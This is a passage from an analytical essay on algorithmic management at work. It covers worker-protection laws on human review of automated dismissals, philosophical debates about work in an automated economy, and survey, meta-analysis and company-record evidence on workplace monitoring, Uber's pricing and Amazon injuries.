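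Business groups thought even this went too far. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint has some basis, because the Act does not define "primarily", and an employer whose reliance on software falls just short of that standard need not corroborate anything. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 100 people would owe $50,000, a small sum for a large company, though a court can order other remedies, including punitive damages.

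### Whether a human check works

All of these rules except the unfinished Quality Jobs Act depend on a person who can catch the software's mistakes. That person needs time and authority. If an employer gives a reviewer 200 cases in an eight-hour day, each gets less than two and a half minutes, which is barely enough to read the file and not enough to telephone the worker. As for authority, Amazon managers told Senate staff that their superiors marked them down for skipping audits, so they would have taken a risk by excusing every trip to the restroom.

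A reviewer who only looks at the system's own data may confirm a bad decision in good faith. In the case of the 48 idle minutes, the scanner log correctly showed that the employee had scanned nothing, but it could not show that they had been in the restroom. Under SB 947, a reviewer may interview witnesses or read a manager's evaluation, but may also corroborate the result with the data that produced it. SmarterArticles describes this as checking a machine's work with the machine's own numbers. Fisher Phillips warned employers that clicking "approve" would probably not be enough under the February version of the bill, but the final text gives them more room to try doing only that.

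Courts can treat a decision as automated even when a person has signed off on it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whom Uber had cut off after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the judges found the staff's part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated under the GDPR. But the drivers needed lawyers and years to get this ruling. Later in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning may apply to an employer whose managers nearly always follow a ranking.

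The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the available studies that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to the software when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the result worse. He also worries that the presence of a human makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green studied government, where officials often judge strangers from a file. A supervisor who knows that a packer has a bad back might do better, provided the supervisor is free to act on that knowledge.

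An employer could test its reviewers by slipping in cases it knows to be wrong. An approval rate of 999 dismissals in 1,000 could mean that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't reading the files. If they also approve most of the planted mistakes, the review is a formality. None of the laws described here clearly requires such a test. The Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving reviewers a fair chance to do their job, because it protects them from retaliation, but a platform could still give them too many cases to review properly.

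Even a perfect reviewer would hold the packer to her 37-second target, because review corrects mistakes in applying a rule, and she may really have taken 45 seconds. She needs some influence over the target itself. Since 2022, California has barred large warehouse employers from setting quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the restroom. Aloisi and De Stefano would go further and make the introduction and design of these systems a matter for collective bargaining, because a notice shortly before installation gives workers no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in which consultation improved jobs without reducing productivity. Works councils, which employees elect, already have a similar power in Germany, where an employer needs their agreement or an arbitration ruling before installing technology that can monitor staff.

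This is Anderson's fourth protection, a voice, which most of these laws leave out. It might also deal better with competition than its critics expect. A single warehouse that allowed 50 seconds a box could lose business to one that allowed 37, but a law or an industry-wide contract binds the rival too. It would not bind a warehouse across the border, and it would protect the packers less once their employer could replace them with robots.

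### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the day Aloisi and De Stefano published their article, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he feared a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four guardrails, none of which is specifically about management at work. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and the public should have confidence that AI serves good ends.

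The European Trade Union Confederation's statement *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* asks for workplace AI rules based on a "human-in-control" principle. The wording is close to Burnham's, but the two differ on which human should be in control. A warehouse system that speeds up packing exactly as the employer asked does what its users want, and a manager can switch it off, so it could pass Burnham's test. Anderson would still call the warehouse a private government, because the packer has no say in how it is run. Burnham also said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but that gives workers a voice only as voters.

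The workplace laws have the opposite gap, because they would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a model. They also assume that somebody at the company understands its software well enough to overrule it. Demokraatti reports that, at worst, even a worker's supervisor cannot explain a decision. A human check then fails for much the same reason that worries Burnham, though on a far smaller scale. An AI-run firm in California would still be an employer under SB 947, and if its agents made the decisions, it would need a human to corroborate a dismissal. It could hire someone for the purpose, but the same agents could decide how long that person had for each case and whether to keep them on.

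## Does a person need an economic role to matter?

If an AI-run firm employs someone only to approve dismissals, that person has a salary, a job title and a legally required role. Whether they matter depends on what "matter" means. People who ask whether humans would stay relevant in an automated economy may be thinking of bargaining power, social recognition, contribution to others, or self-rule.

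Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by withholding something that others want. Recognition is other people's respect. People contribute when they do something that others need or benefit from. Self-rule, the personal side of human sovereignty, means that people run their own lives and have a say in the rules they live under.

Most people matter in some ways but not in others. A hospital cleaner protects patients from infection, but few people notice her, and the hospital could replace her within a week. A retired film star may have many admirers and no boss but contribute very little. Many doctors in ancient Rome were slaves, so a doctor could be skilled, respected and useful and still be someone's property.

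Slavery also exposes a gap in Duvenaud's argument that life can only get so bad for people whom others need. Cotton planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them appallingly. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to work and survive the refusal, so keeping people useful does not guarantee that they will be free. People who are free without jobs may still not feel useful or respected.

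### The case for a productive role

Workers' bargaining power comes partly from knowing things their employer does not. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, points out that one brain can hold only a tiny part of the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so companies depend on many people who each know something useful. A worker can't sell her knowledge outright, so the company has to keep paying her, and often has to listen to her too. Once the knowledge is in software, the company can own it, copy it and do without her.

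Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which machines do what people already do, from augmentation, in which machines let people do new things. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. He accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely. But people who lived on their share could do little to stop whoever controlled the technology from reducing it later. He calls this position, in which people without power have no way to improve their situation, the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human.

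Augmentation protects people only while a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat a computer alone, but the human partner now adds almost nothing. The argument also applies better to workers as a group than to most individuals. A hospital needs cleaners but can easily replace any one of them, so a cleaner needs a union more than a surgeon does.

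Work can also matter to people for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog describe four goods that work can provide besides money. Excellence is getting good at something difficult or making something well. Social contribution is being useful to society. Community is doing things together with rough equals. Recognition is the esteem of others, and for most adults today a job offers the best chance of getting it.

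A job can supply some of these goods without the others. Gheaus and Herzog mention a lonely gravedigger, who contributes to society without company or praise, and a team making cheap ornaments, whose members may have a strong sense of community even though their product is trivial. A hedge fund can offer skilled work, friendly colleagues and prestige while doing society no good.

Money cannot buy these goods, and most people want at least some of them. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that an economy is unjust if jobs deny people these goods and also leave too little time to find them elsewhere. They add that constant micromanagement can make it impossible to experience a workplace as a community. By that standard, the packer with 37 seconds for each box already gets little from her job except pay, and would lose few of these goods if a robot took it over, far fewer than a nurse would.

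The philosophy paper *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for underrating contribution as a good of work. It argues that people generally want the other goods of work only if they also want to spend part of their lives helping others. That claim seems too strong for a violin maker who cares mainly about violins, but it probably describes many nurses and teachers.

Some philosophers also think work holds societies together, as Jean-Philippe Deranty argues in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*. Ober and Tasioulas, in *Work, Play, Reality*, argue that people who contribute through their work gain justified self-esteem, which helps them treat one another as equals in a democracy. But an economy can have plenty of jobs and still distribute respect badly. According to Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks many working people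 are angry because money managers get more prestige than people who produce valuable goods.

### What popes have taught about work

Catholic teaching makes a religious case for work. In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), a formal letter on church teaching known as an encyclical, Pope Leo XIII defended workers' associations and a wage that a family could live on. He also wanted workers to be able to save and acquire property. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that work has value mainly because a person does it, whatever the job, and that labour should come before capital.

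Pope Leo XIV told cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of the encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and that AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour". He signed his own first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, which would concentrate power, damage truth and reduce people to data. This warning concerns recognition and self-rule at least as much as jobs.

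In Catholic teaching, people have worth because God made them in his image, not because they work. Work is one way of expressing that worth. In Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden to tend it before the Fall, so work is not simply a punishment. A Catholic can therefore believe that an unemployed person matters fully and also that a society wrongs people when it leaves them with nothing to do. A non-believer could accept both conclusions but would need other reasons.

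### Life after work

The Bible also praises the lilies of the field, which "toil not", and the economist John Maynard Keynes used them to describe the people a rich society would come to admire. Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He thought people might never satisfy the desire to outdo their neighbours, but they could meet their other needs and turn to non-economic purposes. Their lasting problem would be how to use their freedom well.

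Keynes viewed the prospect of an age of leisure with some dread. He feared something like a general nervous breakdown, and he thought that most rich people without duties or ties had already failed "disastrously" at living well. This was only his impression, but it led him to expect that for ages to come everyone would need some work to be content. He suggested sharing the remaining work through a fifteen-hour week. His essay therefore supports the case for a life without any work less strongly than its reputation suggests.

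Incomes in Britain and America have grown about as much as Keynes predicted, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he expected. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames the well-off for taking most of the gains in productivity since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. If that is right, Keynes understood the technology but overlooked that someone would need the bargaining power to insist on shorter hours for everyone.

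The legal philosopher John Danaher is more hostile to work than Keynes was. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that paid work is bad as a system, even if many people like their jobs. Each person may have good reason to take part, yet the result is worse for most of them. For example, an employee who answers emails at midnight may improve her chances of promotion, but if all her colleagues do the same, they all lose their evenings and nobody gets ahead. Danaher also objects to insecurity, inequality and domination at work, and thinks technology is making all three worse.

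Danaher admits that ending work would create a difficulty, because AI good enough to do nearly all paid work would probably also take over much of science and charity, where many people find a purpose. His solution is to withdraw into games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then he wouldn't be playing golf. Danaher adds that games serve no larger purpose, although the skill, friendship and disappointment in them are real. A cabinetmaker who worked by hand after machines could make better tables would be playing a game in this sense, and might do finer work without customers to satisfy.

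In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) also considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but he prefers a "virtual utopia" of game-like pursuits. He still warns that automation outside work could manipulate and dominate people, and make them passive recipients of benefits who no longer change anything themselves.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, considers the extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a world in which people have solved their political problems and technology has developed about as far as it can. Even leisure would lose some of its purpose there, because nobody would have to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. Bostrom thinks that life could still be very good, because people could have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves goals and keep up traditions.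 A machine might visit your grandmother's grave more reliably than you do, but it couldn't honour her on your behalf if what mattered was that you did it yourself.

Brynjolfsson worries about how people could keep their share of the wealth that machines produce. Danaher and Bostrom don't answer this worry, because Danaher assumes that people share fairly in that wealth and Bostrom assumes that politics has gone well.

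Ober and Tasioulas object to the games themselves. They think an achievement requires a worthwhile end as well as skill, so for most people chess or golf cannot replace what they achieve as a nurse or a farmer. They also doubt that achievement is the main value of games, since factory workers who play football at lunch mostly do it for fun. This is a good objection to a life spent only on games, but it is less convincing against a life without paid work, because people can pursue friendship, beauty or knowledge without pay. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* argues, like Danaher, that automation would leave a gap in achievement. It rejects games as the way to fill it, but argues that life without wages could still be meaningful enough in other ways.

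### People who already do no paid work

Anyone who thinks that a person's standing depends on production has to explain the position of children, unpaid carers, people too disabled to work, and the retired. If people matter because they produce things, then babies and retired miners do not matter. Few people believe this when it is stated plainly, but a society can still treat these groups as if it were true.

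Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. Under this definition, a woman who looks after her elderly father is working, even though she may get little recognition for it. If her father can no longer do anything for anyone, he does no work even in this broad sense, but he still matters because he is a person whose life can go well or badly.

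Defenders of a productive role can accept this. Gheaus and Herzog claim only that society should not deny people goods they want, not that people earn their worth by working. John Paul II insisted both that disabled people are fully human and have full rights, and that societies should open work to them. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom Althorpe and Finneron-Burns quote, regards the link between work and esteem as a cultural belief that could change.

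The objection therefore defeats the claim that production gives people their moral worth. It is much weaker against the argument from bargaining power, because people without jobs now live among people who have them. A pension is safe partly because workers pay for it, expect to need one themselves, and can vote or strike to protect it. The decent treatment of pensioners today therefore does not show that people would be equally safe in a society where almost no one works. They might be, though, because pensioners also have votes of their own.

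Disabled people have shown that a person can run their own life without a job. Since the 1970s, the independent-living movement has campaigned for disabled people to control their own support, for example by using public money to hire and direct their assistants. Someone who does this may never earn a wage, but can decide when to get up and who comes into the house. A person who gets the same hours of care from an agency, at times the agency chooses, has less control over their life, although the care costs just as much.

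### Finding the goods of work elsewhere

Gheaus and Herzog concede that people would depend much less on their jobs for the goods of work if they had shorter hours or a basic income. They add in a note that opportunities for these goods could still be unfairly distributed, because some jobs offer a better chance to excel and respected volunteer positions may be scarce. If 500 people apply for 20 volunteer places at a hospice, for example, most will have to look for another way to be useful.

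Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think people now find excellence, community and meaning at work mainly because they spend so much time there. Runners can train hard and enjoy their club even if robots run faster. Contribution is different because they define it as doing something society needs, which is work. Friends who play at building a house may enjoy themselves, but they do not contribute in this sense if robots would build one for anyone who needed it.

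Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suspect that this loss would eventually stop mattering. People value contribution because they depend on one another, so if machines met nearly all their needs, the ideal of the useful citizen might seem old-fashioned. That is possible, but it could take generations, and a 50-year-old bookkeeper who lost her job in the meantime would still want to be useful.

They also expect some work to remain. A machine might cook for an old man and help him wash, but they think caring for him properly also takes empathy, which machines lack. If so, people could still contribute as parents and carers, although women would probably do most of this work unless societies made an effort to share it. The prediction rests partly on the belief that machines lack feelings, which others dispute. It also assumes that a good imitation of empathy would not satisfy the old man, but it might.

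### Jobs that nobody needs

If people want jobs for reasons other than money, a government could create some. Suppose it pays 1,000 people to check tax forms that software has already checked without error. They would have an income and colleagues, and their neighbours might respect them if they didn't know what the job involved. But the checkers would contribute nothing, and they would have no bargaining power because a strike would disrupt nothing.

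Ober and Tasioulas think that a lack of worthwhile ends explains why many people are unfulfilled in well-paid but pointless office jobs. Such a job is not even a good game, because, as Danaher points out, people have to keep their jobs to live, however trivial the tasks are. The tax checkers would probably be better off if they had the same money and were free to choose their own pastime.

A job can be worth doing even if a machine could do it. If a country reserved teaching for people, its teachers would still do good. They would also have bargaining power, because a strike would close the schools, but the government could end the strike by lifting the ban on machines. The job guarantee that O'Neill and colleagues want could have the same strengths and weakness. A person who approves dismissals at an AI-run firm contributes by catching false accusations, but does nothing useful if they approve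 everything.

### An income that someone else can stop

Whether a secure income makes people free depends on who can stop the payment and how. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive $2,500 a month. An administrator can cut Anna's payment at any time without giving a reason. Only the legislature can cut Ben's, and it must vote to do so twice, with an election in between. He can also challenge mistakes in court.

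If nobody ever cuts either payment, Anna and Ben receive the same money all their lives. But Anna has a reason to avoid annoying the administrator and might think twice before joining a protest. This is domination in Pettit's sense. Ben also depends on other people's decisions, but those people have to follow rules and answer to voters.

Wages can stop too, but an employer who dismisses a useful worker loses her work, whereas a government that stops Ben's payment saves $30,000 a year. Ben therefore depends more than a worker does on the rules, and on people who can make officials obey them. If he had saved a year's payments, he could support himself for a year while he fought a cut, provided the courts protected his savings.

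Ober and Tasioulas doubt that a basic income would last. They think that people who lost their productive roles would also lose skills and status, weakening the sense of equality on which democracy relies. They offer no direct evidence for this prediction, but it points to a condition for freedom under a basic income. People without jobs would need some other way to ensure that those in power face consequences for ignoring them.

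### Which disagreements evidence could settle

This debate depends partly on factual questions: whether people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work, whether clubs and families provide as much community as workplaces do, and whether voters can protect a basic income for decades. The history of states that did not need their citizens' work can help answer some of these questions, as can studies of well-being among people without jobs.

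Evidence cannot settle whether an achievement must have a worthwhile goal, whether people deserve more esteem for being useful, or whether it is bad to depend on a power that never does any harm. Suppose a country pays everyone a generous income for 200 years, and people there say they are happy with their families and their games. Danaher could reasonably call that a success. Ober and Tasioulas could still think that most of what people achieved was trivial, and Pettit would ask whether anyone could have stopped the payments at will.

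## What algorithmic management does to workers

Millions of people already take instructions from software, so researchers can survey them about it. The surveys show how common the practice is and how these people's jobs compare with other jobs. They are weaker evidence of whether the software caused the differences, because employers may use it most in jobs that were already stressful and badly paid. Company records are better evidence of cause, and experiments are the best, although some experiments took place in settings very different from a warehouse.

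### What managers report

The highest estimates of how many firms use algorithmic management come from managers. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States whether their firms used any of fifteen algorithmic management tools. In the United States, 90% said yes, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. About 76% of the American managers said their firms used ten or more of the tools, while European firms most often used between three and five.

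European firms seem to prefer the milder tools. In the four countries, 69% of firms use software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% to evaluate them. The gap between continents is widest for monitoring workers' conversations and messages. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of American firms do this, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

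In an OECD survey of managers, about 60% said that algorithmic management software improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information and letting them decide faster. Managers also said that it often made their own jobs more satisfying. But nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about it, and 27% thought it did not adequately protect workers' health. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers more often saw no change or an increase. The survey did not include the workers managed with the software.

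### What employees report

The largest survey of workers is AIM-WORK, which the European Commission's research centre ran in all 27 EU countries. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Interviewers dialled random mobile numbers between October 2024 and January 2025 and spoke to 70,316 people of working age. They asked what employers monitored with digital tools, and whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers usually do. The table gives the share of employees who said yes.

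| The employer digitally monitors | Share | An automatic system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | Allocates shifts | 24% |
| Entry, exit or movement, e.g. by swipe card | 36% | Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Activity, by camera | 14% | Awards points or prizes | 13% |
| Internet use | 14% | Ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
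| Keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% | Can cancel shifts after low ratings | 7% |
| Vehicle location | 8% | Sets the pace of work | 5% |
| Social media | 7% | Allocates work by customer ratings | 4% |

Only about half of the monitored employees said their employer had explicitly told them they were being monitored. Employers in Bulgaria, Malta and Romania use cameras to monitor about half of employees, compared with only 5% in Germany and Austria.

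A second survey used a different method, face-to-face interviews. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, interviewed more than 36,600 people in 35 countries for its *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026) draws on those interviews and reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. These figures include employees for whom a program does the task only "to some extent", according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

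### Why managers and workers give such different figures

The managers answered for their whole firms, while the workers answered only for themselves. Suppose there are ten firms with 100 workers each, and eight of the firms each use a program to plan shifts for 25 of their workers. A survey of managers would correctly find that 80% of firms use algorithmic management, and a survey of workers would correctly find that 20% of workers are under it.

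The OECD also set a lower threshold for adoption. It counted a firm as an adopter if it used any one of fifteen tools, including software that collects data about workers without processing it, such as an electronic time clock. If each tool were in use at only 10% of firms, and firms picked their tools at random, 79% of firms would still have at least one (1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79). The OECD's own 79% did not arise this way, since firms don't pick tools at random and most European adopters have several. But the example shows that an overall adoption rate is a poor guide to how common any one practice is. A café whose only tool matches staff to opening hours counts the same as a warehouse that times every scan. The OECD itself attributes its high rates to the breadth of its definition.

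Question wording also affects survey results among workers. The two European surveys took place at about the same time and found similar rates of automated tasks (21% and 18%), but AIM-WORK found automated scheduling more than twice as common as the other survey did. AIM-WORK asked about shifts "automatically allocated" through a digital device, while the other survey asked whether a program determines workers' hours. Someone whose manager writes the rota and sends it out through an app might well say yes to the first question and no to the second.

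A manager who bought software to rank workers knows that it does so, but the workers may not know because they may never see the list. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues accept that their monitoring figures could be too low for this reason.

Systems that set the pace of work, as in the packer's 37 seconds, affect about one EU employee in twenty. Smaller figures like this one are more useful than the larger ones for assessing control over people.

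### Whether these jobs are worse

On average, employees who report more automated management practices have barely worse working conditions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues correlated the number of practices employees reported with their stress and their autonomy, meaning their say over the order, method and speed of their work. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 or −1 a perfect one, the correlation was −0.05 for autonomy and 0.01 for stress. One might expect such small correlations if most of the practices are as mild as an automatic rota.

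Working conditions vary with how these practices are combined. About 2% of EU workers, or three to four million people, are subject to physical monitoring, monitoring of their computer activity, automated instructions and automated evaluation all at once. They report stress about 0.2 standard deviations above average and autonomy about 0.25 standard deviations below average. Another 7%, many of them in transport and industry, are subject to both physical monitoring and automated instructions, and their conditions are nearly as bad. But the 9% subject to both computer monitoring and automated evaluation, who work mostly in offices and especially in finance, have about average conditions and somewhat better than average pay.

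Not all of this is due to the software. The most heavily managed group also earns much less than average, and many lorry drivers worked long, lonely hours before their cabs had trackers. The 6% of workers who use no digital tools at all also have low pay and little autonomy, so these conditions can exist without software. But they report the least stress of any group, and the most heavily managed workers report the most. The technology therefore seems more likely to have raised stress than to have lowered pay or autonomy, although people without digital tools differ from other workers in many other ways.

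Eurofound reports separate results for automated scheduling, performance monitoring and task allocation. It calls a job strained when the demands exceed the resources, such as autonomy and support, that help a person meet them. Employees under automated scheduling or performance monitoring report clearly more strain, and the link is weakest for automated task allocation. Among people in strained jobs, performance monitoring goes with more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family and less engagement than one would expect from the strain and the monitoring separately, though the extra effect is small. Automated scheduling, if anything, slightly softens the consequences of strain, possibly because a program that plans shifts well in advance makes a hard job easier to live with.

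### Skilled freelancers under surveillance

The most heavily controlled workers in these surveys are formally self-employed. For *Online platform work in the European Union*, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 people in 15 EU countries who find clients through a platform and work online, such as programmers, translators and tutors. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports that platforms track the time of 78% of them, monitor the messages of 67% and record the screens or keystrokes of 53%. Between 20% and 27% work through platforms that immediately suspend or remove people if their work falls below a threshold.

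Eurofound classes 43% as under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, points and rankings, little choice of tasks, and penalties. Only 14% work with little control of any kind. More than half of the software developers, technology consultants and people providing AI services are under comprehensive control. This counts against Brynjolfsson's argument that workers have bargaining power because they know things their employer doesn't. Eurofound suspects that platforms break professional work into small pieces that software can supervise. If so, a programmer may know a great deal and still be easy to manage and replace on any one piece.

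Eurofound recruited whoever it could reach instead of drawing people at random, so the 43% may be too high or too low for online platform workers in general. The survey would also miss anyone who had already quit because of the surveillance. Respondents aged 50 to 65 face noticeably less surveillance, perhaps because they have the reputation to choose platforms that monitor workers less. Online platform workers are a small group, as platform work of all kinds makes up between 2% and 5% of EU employment in other surveys.

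Some respondents got work they might not have found elsewhere. Among those who worked only through platforms, 32% were homemakers with care responsibilities, 20% were students and 16% were unemployed. An app that logs every keystroke may still be the best option for a mother who needs to work while her child sleeps, which is a reason both to keep such work available and to worry about its terms.

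### Uber's pay algorithm

The best study of Uber uses the company's own records, so it doesn't depend on what people notice and remember, as surveys do. Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. On a £20 fare, a driver who once got £15 might now get £17 or £10. The app does not show drivers the fare, and Uber forbids them to ask the passenger.

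*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips made between 2016 and 2024, using records volunteered by 258 UK Uber drivers. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their data. In the year after dynamic pricing began, Uber's median cut of fares rose, and on some trips its cut reached 50%. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour after inflation. A small number earned more. Drivers also spent more of their time waiting for trips, and past trips became a poor guide to what a similar trip would pay.

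Waiting time matters because Uber pays drivers only from the moment they accept a trip. A British tribunal ruled, and the Supreme Court later agreed, that working time also includes the time a driver spends logged in and available. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours, spends six of them on jobs, and earns £120. That is £20 an hour by Uber's measure and £12 by the tribunal's. If he spends only five of the ten hours on jobs, at the same rate, he earns £100, which is still £20 an hour by Uber's measure but only £10 by the tribunal's. Binns and colleagues found that drivers' actual hourly pay was lower by both measures after Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

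Uber responded to earlier press reports of very high cuts by saying that they were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The weekly average can be normal even if Uber takes 50% of the fare on one trip, but a rise in the median cut is harder to reconcile with a stable share, unless these drivers were unusual.

Drivers who give their data to a campaigning organisation are probably unhappier than most. There was also no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system, so something else that changed in 2023, such as the number of drivers on the road, could explain part of the longer waits. The finding about Uber's cut is more reliable because it comes from comparing two sums of money from the same trip. The records do not include the formula itself.

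That omission matters for the charge of algorithmic wage discrimination, which means paying workers differently for similar work. Veena Dubal coined the term in a 2023 article in the *Columbia Law Review*. She spent years interviewing ride-hailing drivers in California, some of whom compared the app to gambling. Uber's British system seems to meet her broad definition. Binns and colleagues found that pay became less predictable and more unequal between drivers.

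A more disturbing charge is that the app learns the lowest pay each driver will accept and offers only that. Neither study proves this. Two drivers can earn different amounts because one works near an airport, and Uber does not disclose everything that goes into the price. To settle the question, someone would have to offer the same trip at the same moment to two drivers in the same place who differ only in their history, then compare the pay offered. Uber could run this test quickly, but it would be very hard for outsiders.

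### Speed and injuries at Amazon

The main worry about Amazon's warehouses is that the pace injures people. In their full report, published in December 2024, the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They used the injury figures that Amazon gives the government.

In 2020 Amazon began an internal study, Project Soteria, which found a link between speed and injuries. According to the Senate staff, it examined two temporary changes Amazon made during the pandemic, a pause in discipline for slow work and more time off, and found that both reduced the risk of injury. Project Soteria recommended keeping the changes, but Amazon declined. A later study, Project Elderwand, estimated that a picker could repeat the same movements up to 1,940 times in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a back injury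 rose, or about once every 18 or 19 seconds if the picker took no breaks.

Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on selective and outdated information. The company said a later internal review had found the Soteria analysis mistaken, and that its injury rate had fallen by more than a quarter since 2019. It has also objected to comparisons with the industry average, which includes many smaller warehouses with different work.

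Each side's evidence is incomplete. The Senate staff saw only some of Amazon's documents and interviewed workers who had chosen to talk to them. Injury totals can't separate the effect of timing every scan from that of heavy boxes, long shifts or the layout of the building. Amazon's falling injury rate can't either, because better equipment can make a warehouse safer while the pace remains harmful. The temporary pause in discipline is the closest thing to an experiment, because it eased the pressure on workers while the boxes stayed the same, but it happened during a pandemic that changed much else. Amazon could publish the data and let outside researchers check which of its two internal reviews was right. The claim that the pace causes injuries is plausible and has some support from Amazon's own staff, but it is less secure than the finding about Uber's cut.

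### Data workers in Africa and Asia

None of this evidence covers the people in poorer countries who label data for AI companies or remove violent videos from social media. Aapti Institute's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with workers' organisers, researchers and others. Participants described companies that verify workers' identities by webcam, measure idle time, count keystrokes, and warn or remove workers who are too slow or inaccurate.

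Interviews with experts can't show how common any of this is, but the experts described firms where people still do some of the managing. In one firm people assigned the tasks, and in others workers report to human team leaders. One interviewee knew of a worker under strain who had been able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter load. Where software replaces that supervisor, the worker may have nobody to ask, and a survey question about monitoring would not reveal that loss.

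### What monitoring does when researchers pool the studies

In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined results from 94 samples, with more than 23,000 people, to estimate the overall effects of monitoring. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but it increased stress, whatever form it took. People had better attitudes towards monitoring that was open and less invasive.

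Monitoring has a modest effect on stress. In another meta-analysis, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and of almost exactly zero between monitoring and performance. If half of a group of 200 workers were monitored and half were highly stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55 of the monitored workers were highly stressed, compared with 45 of the others.

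Unlike the European surveys, these reviews include experiments in which researchers decided who would be monitored, which rules out the explanation that monitored jobs were worse to begin with. But experiments on monitoring often give students a short task in a laboratory. Monitoring could affect a packer who comes back every day and can lose her job more than a student who gets paid and goes home after an hour, though the packer might also get used to it.

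Even if monitoring doesn't improve performance on average, many firms may have reasons to pay for it. Some may overestimate the benefits. Monitoring may still work in some cases, for instance against theft, and a company may want records for reasons other than speed. Eurofound notes that regulation partly drives the practice in finance and transport.

### An AI system that interviews applicants

The best experiment on AI in hiring had a more positive result. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters then read or listened to the interview, checked a test score and decided whom to hire.

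Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, with about 97 offers per thousand applicants instead of 87. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Reports of gender discrimination fell by nearly half. The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The transcripts suggest that it did better because it more consistently got applicants to talk about things that mattered for the job.

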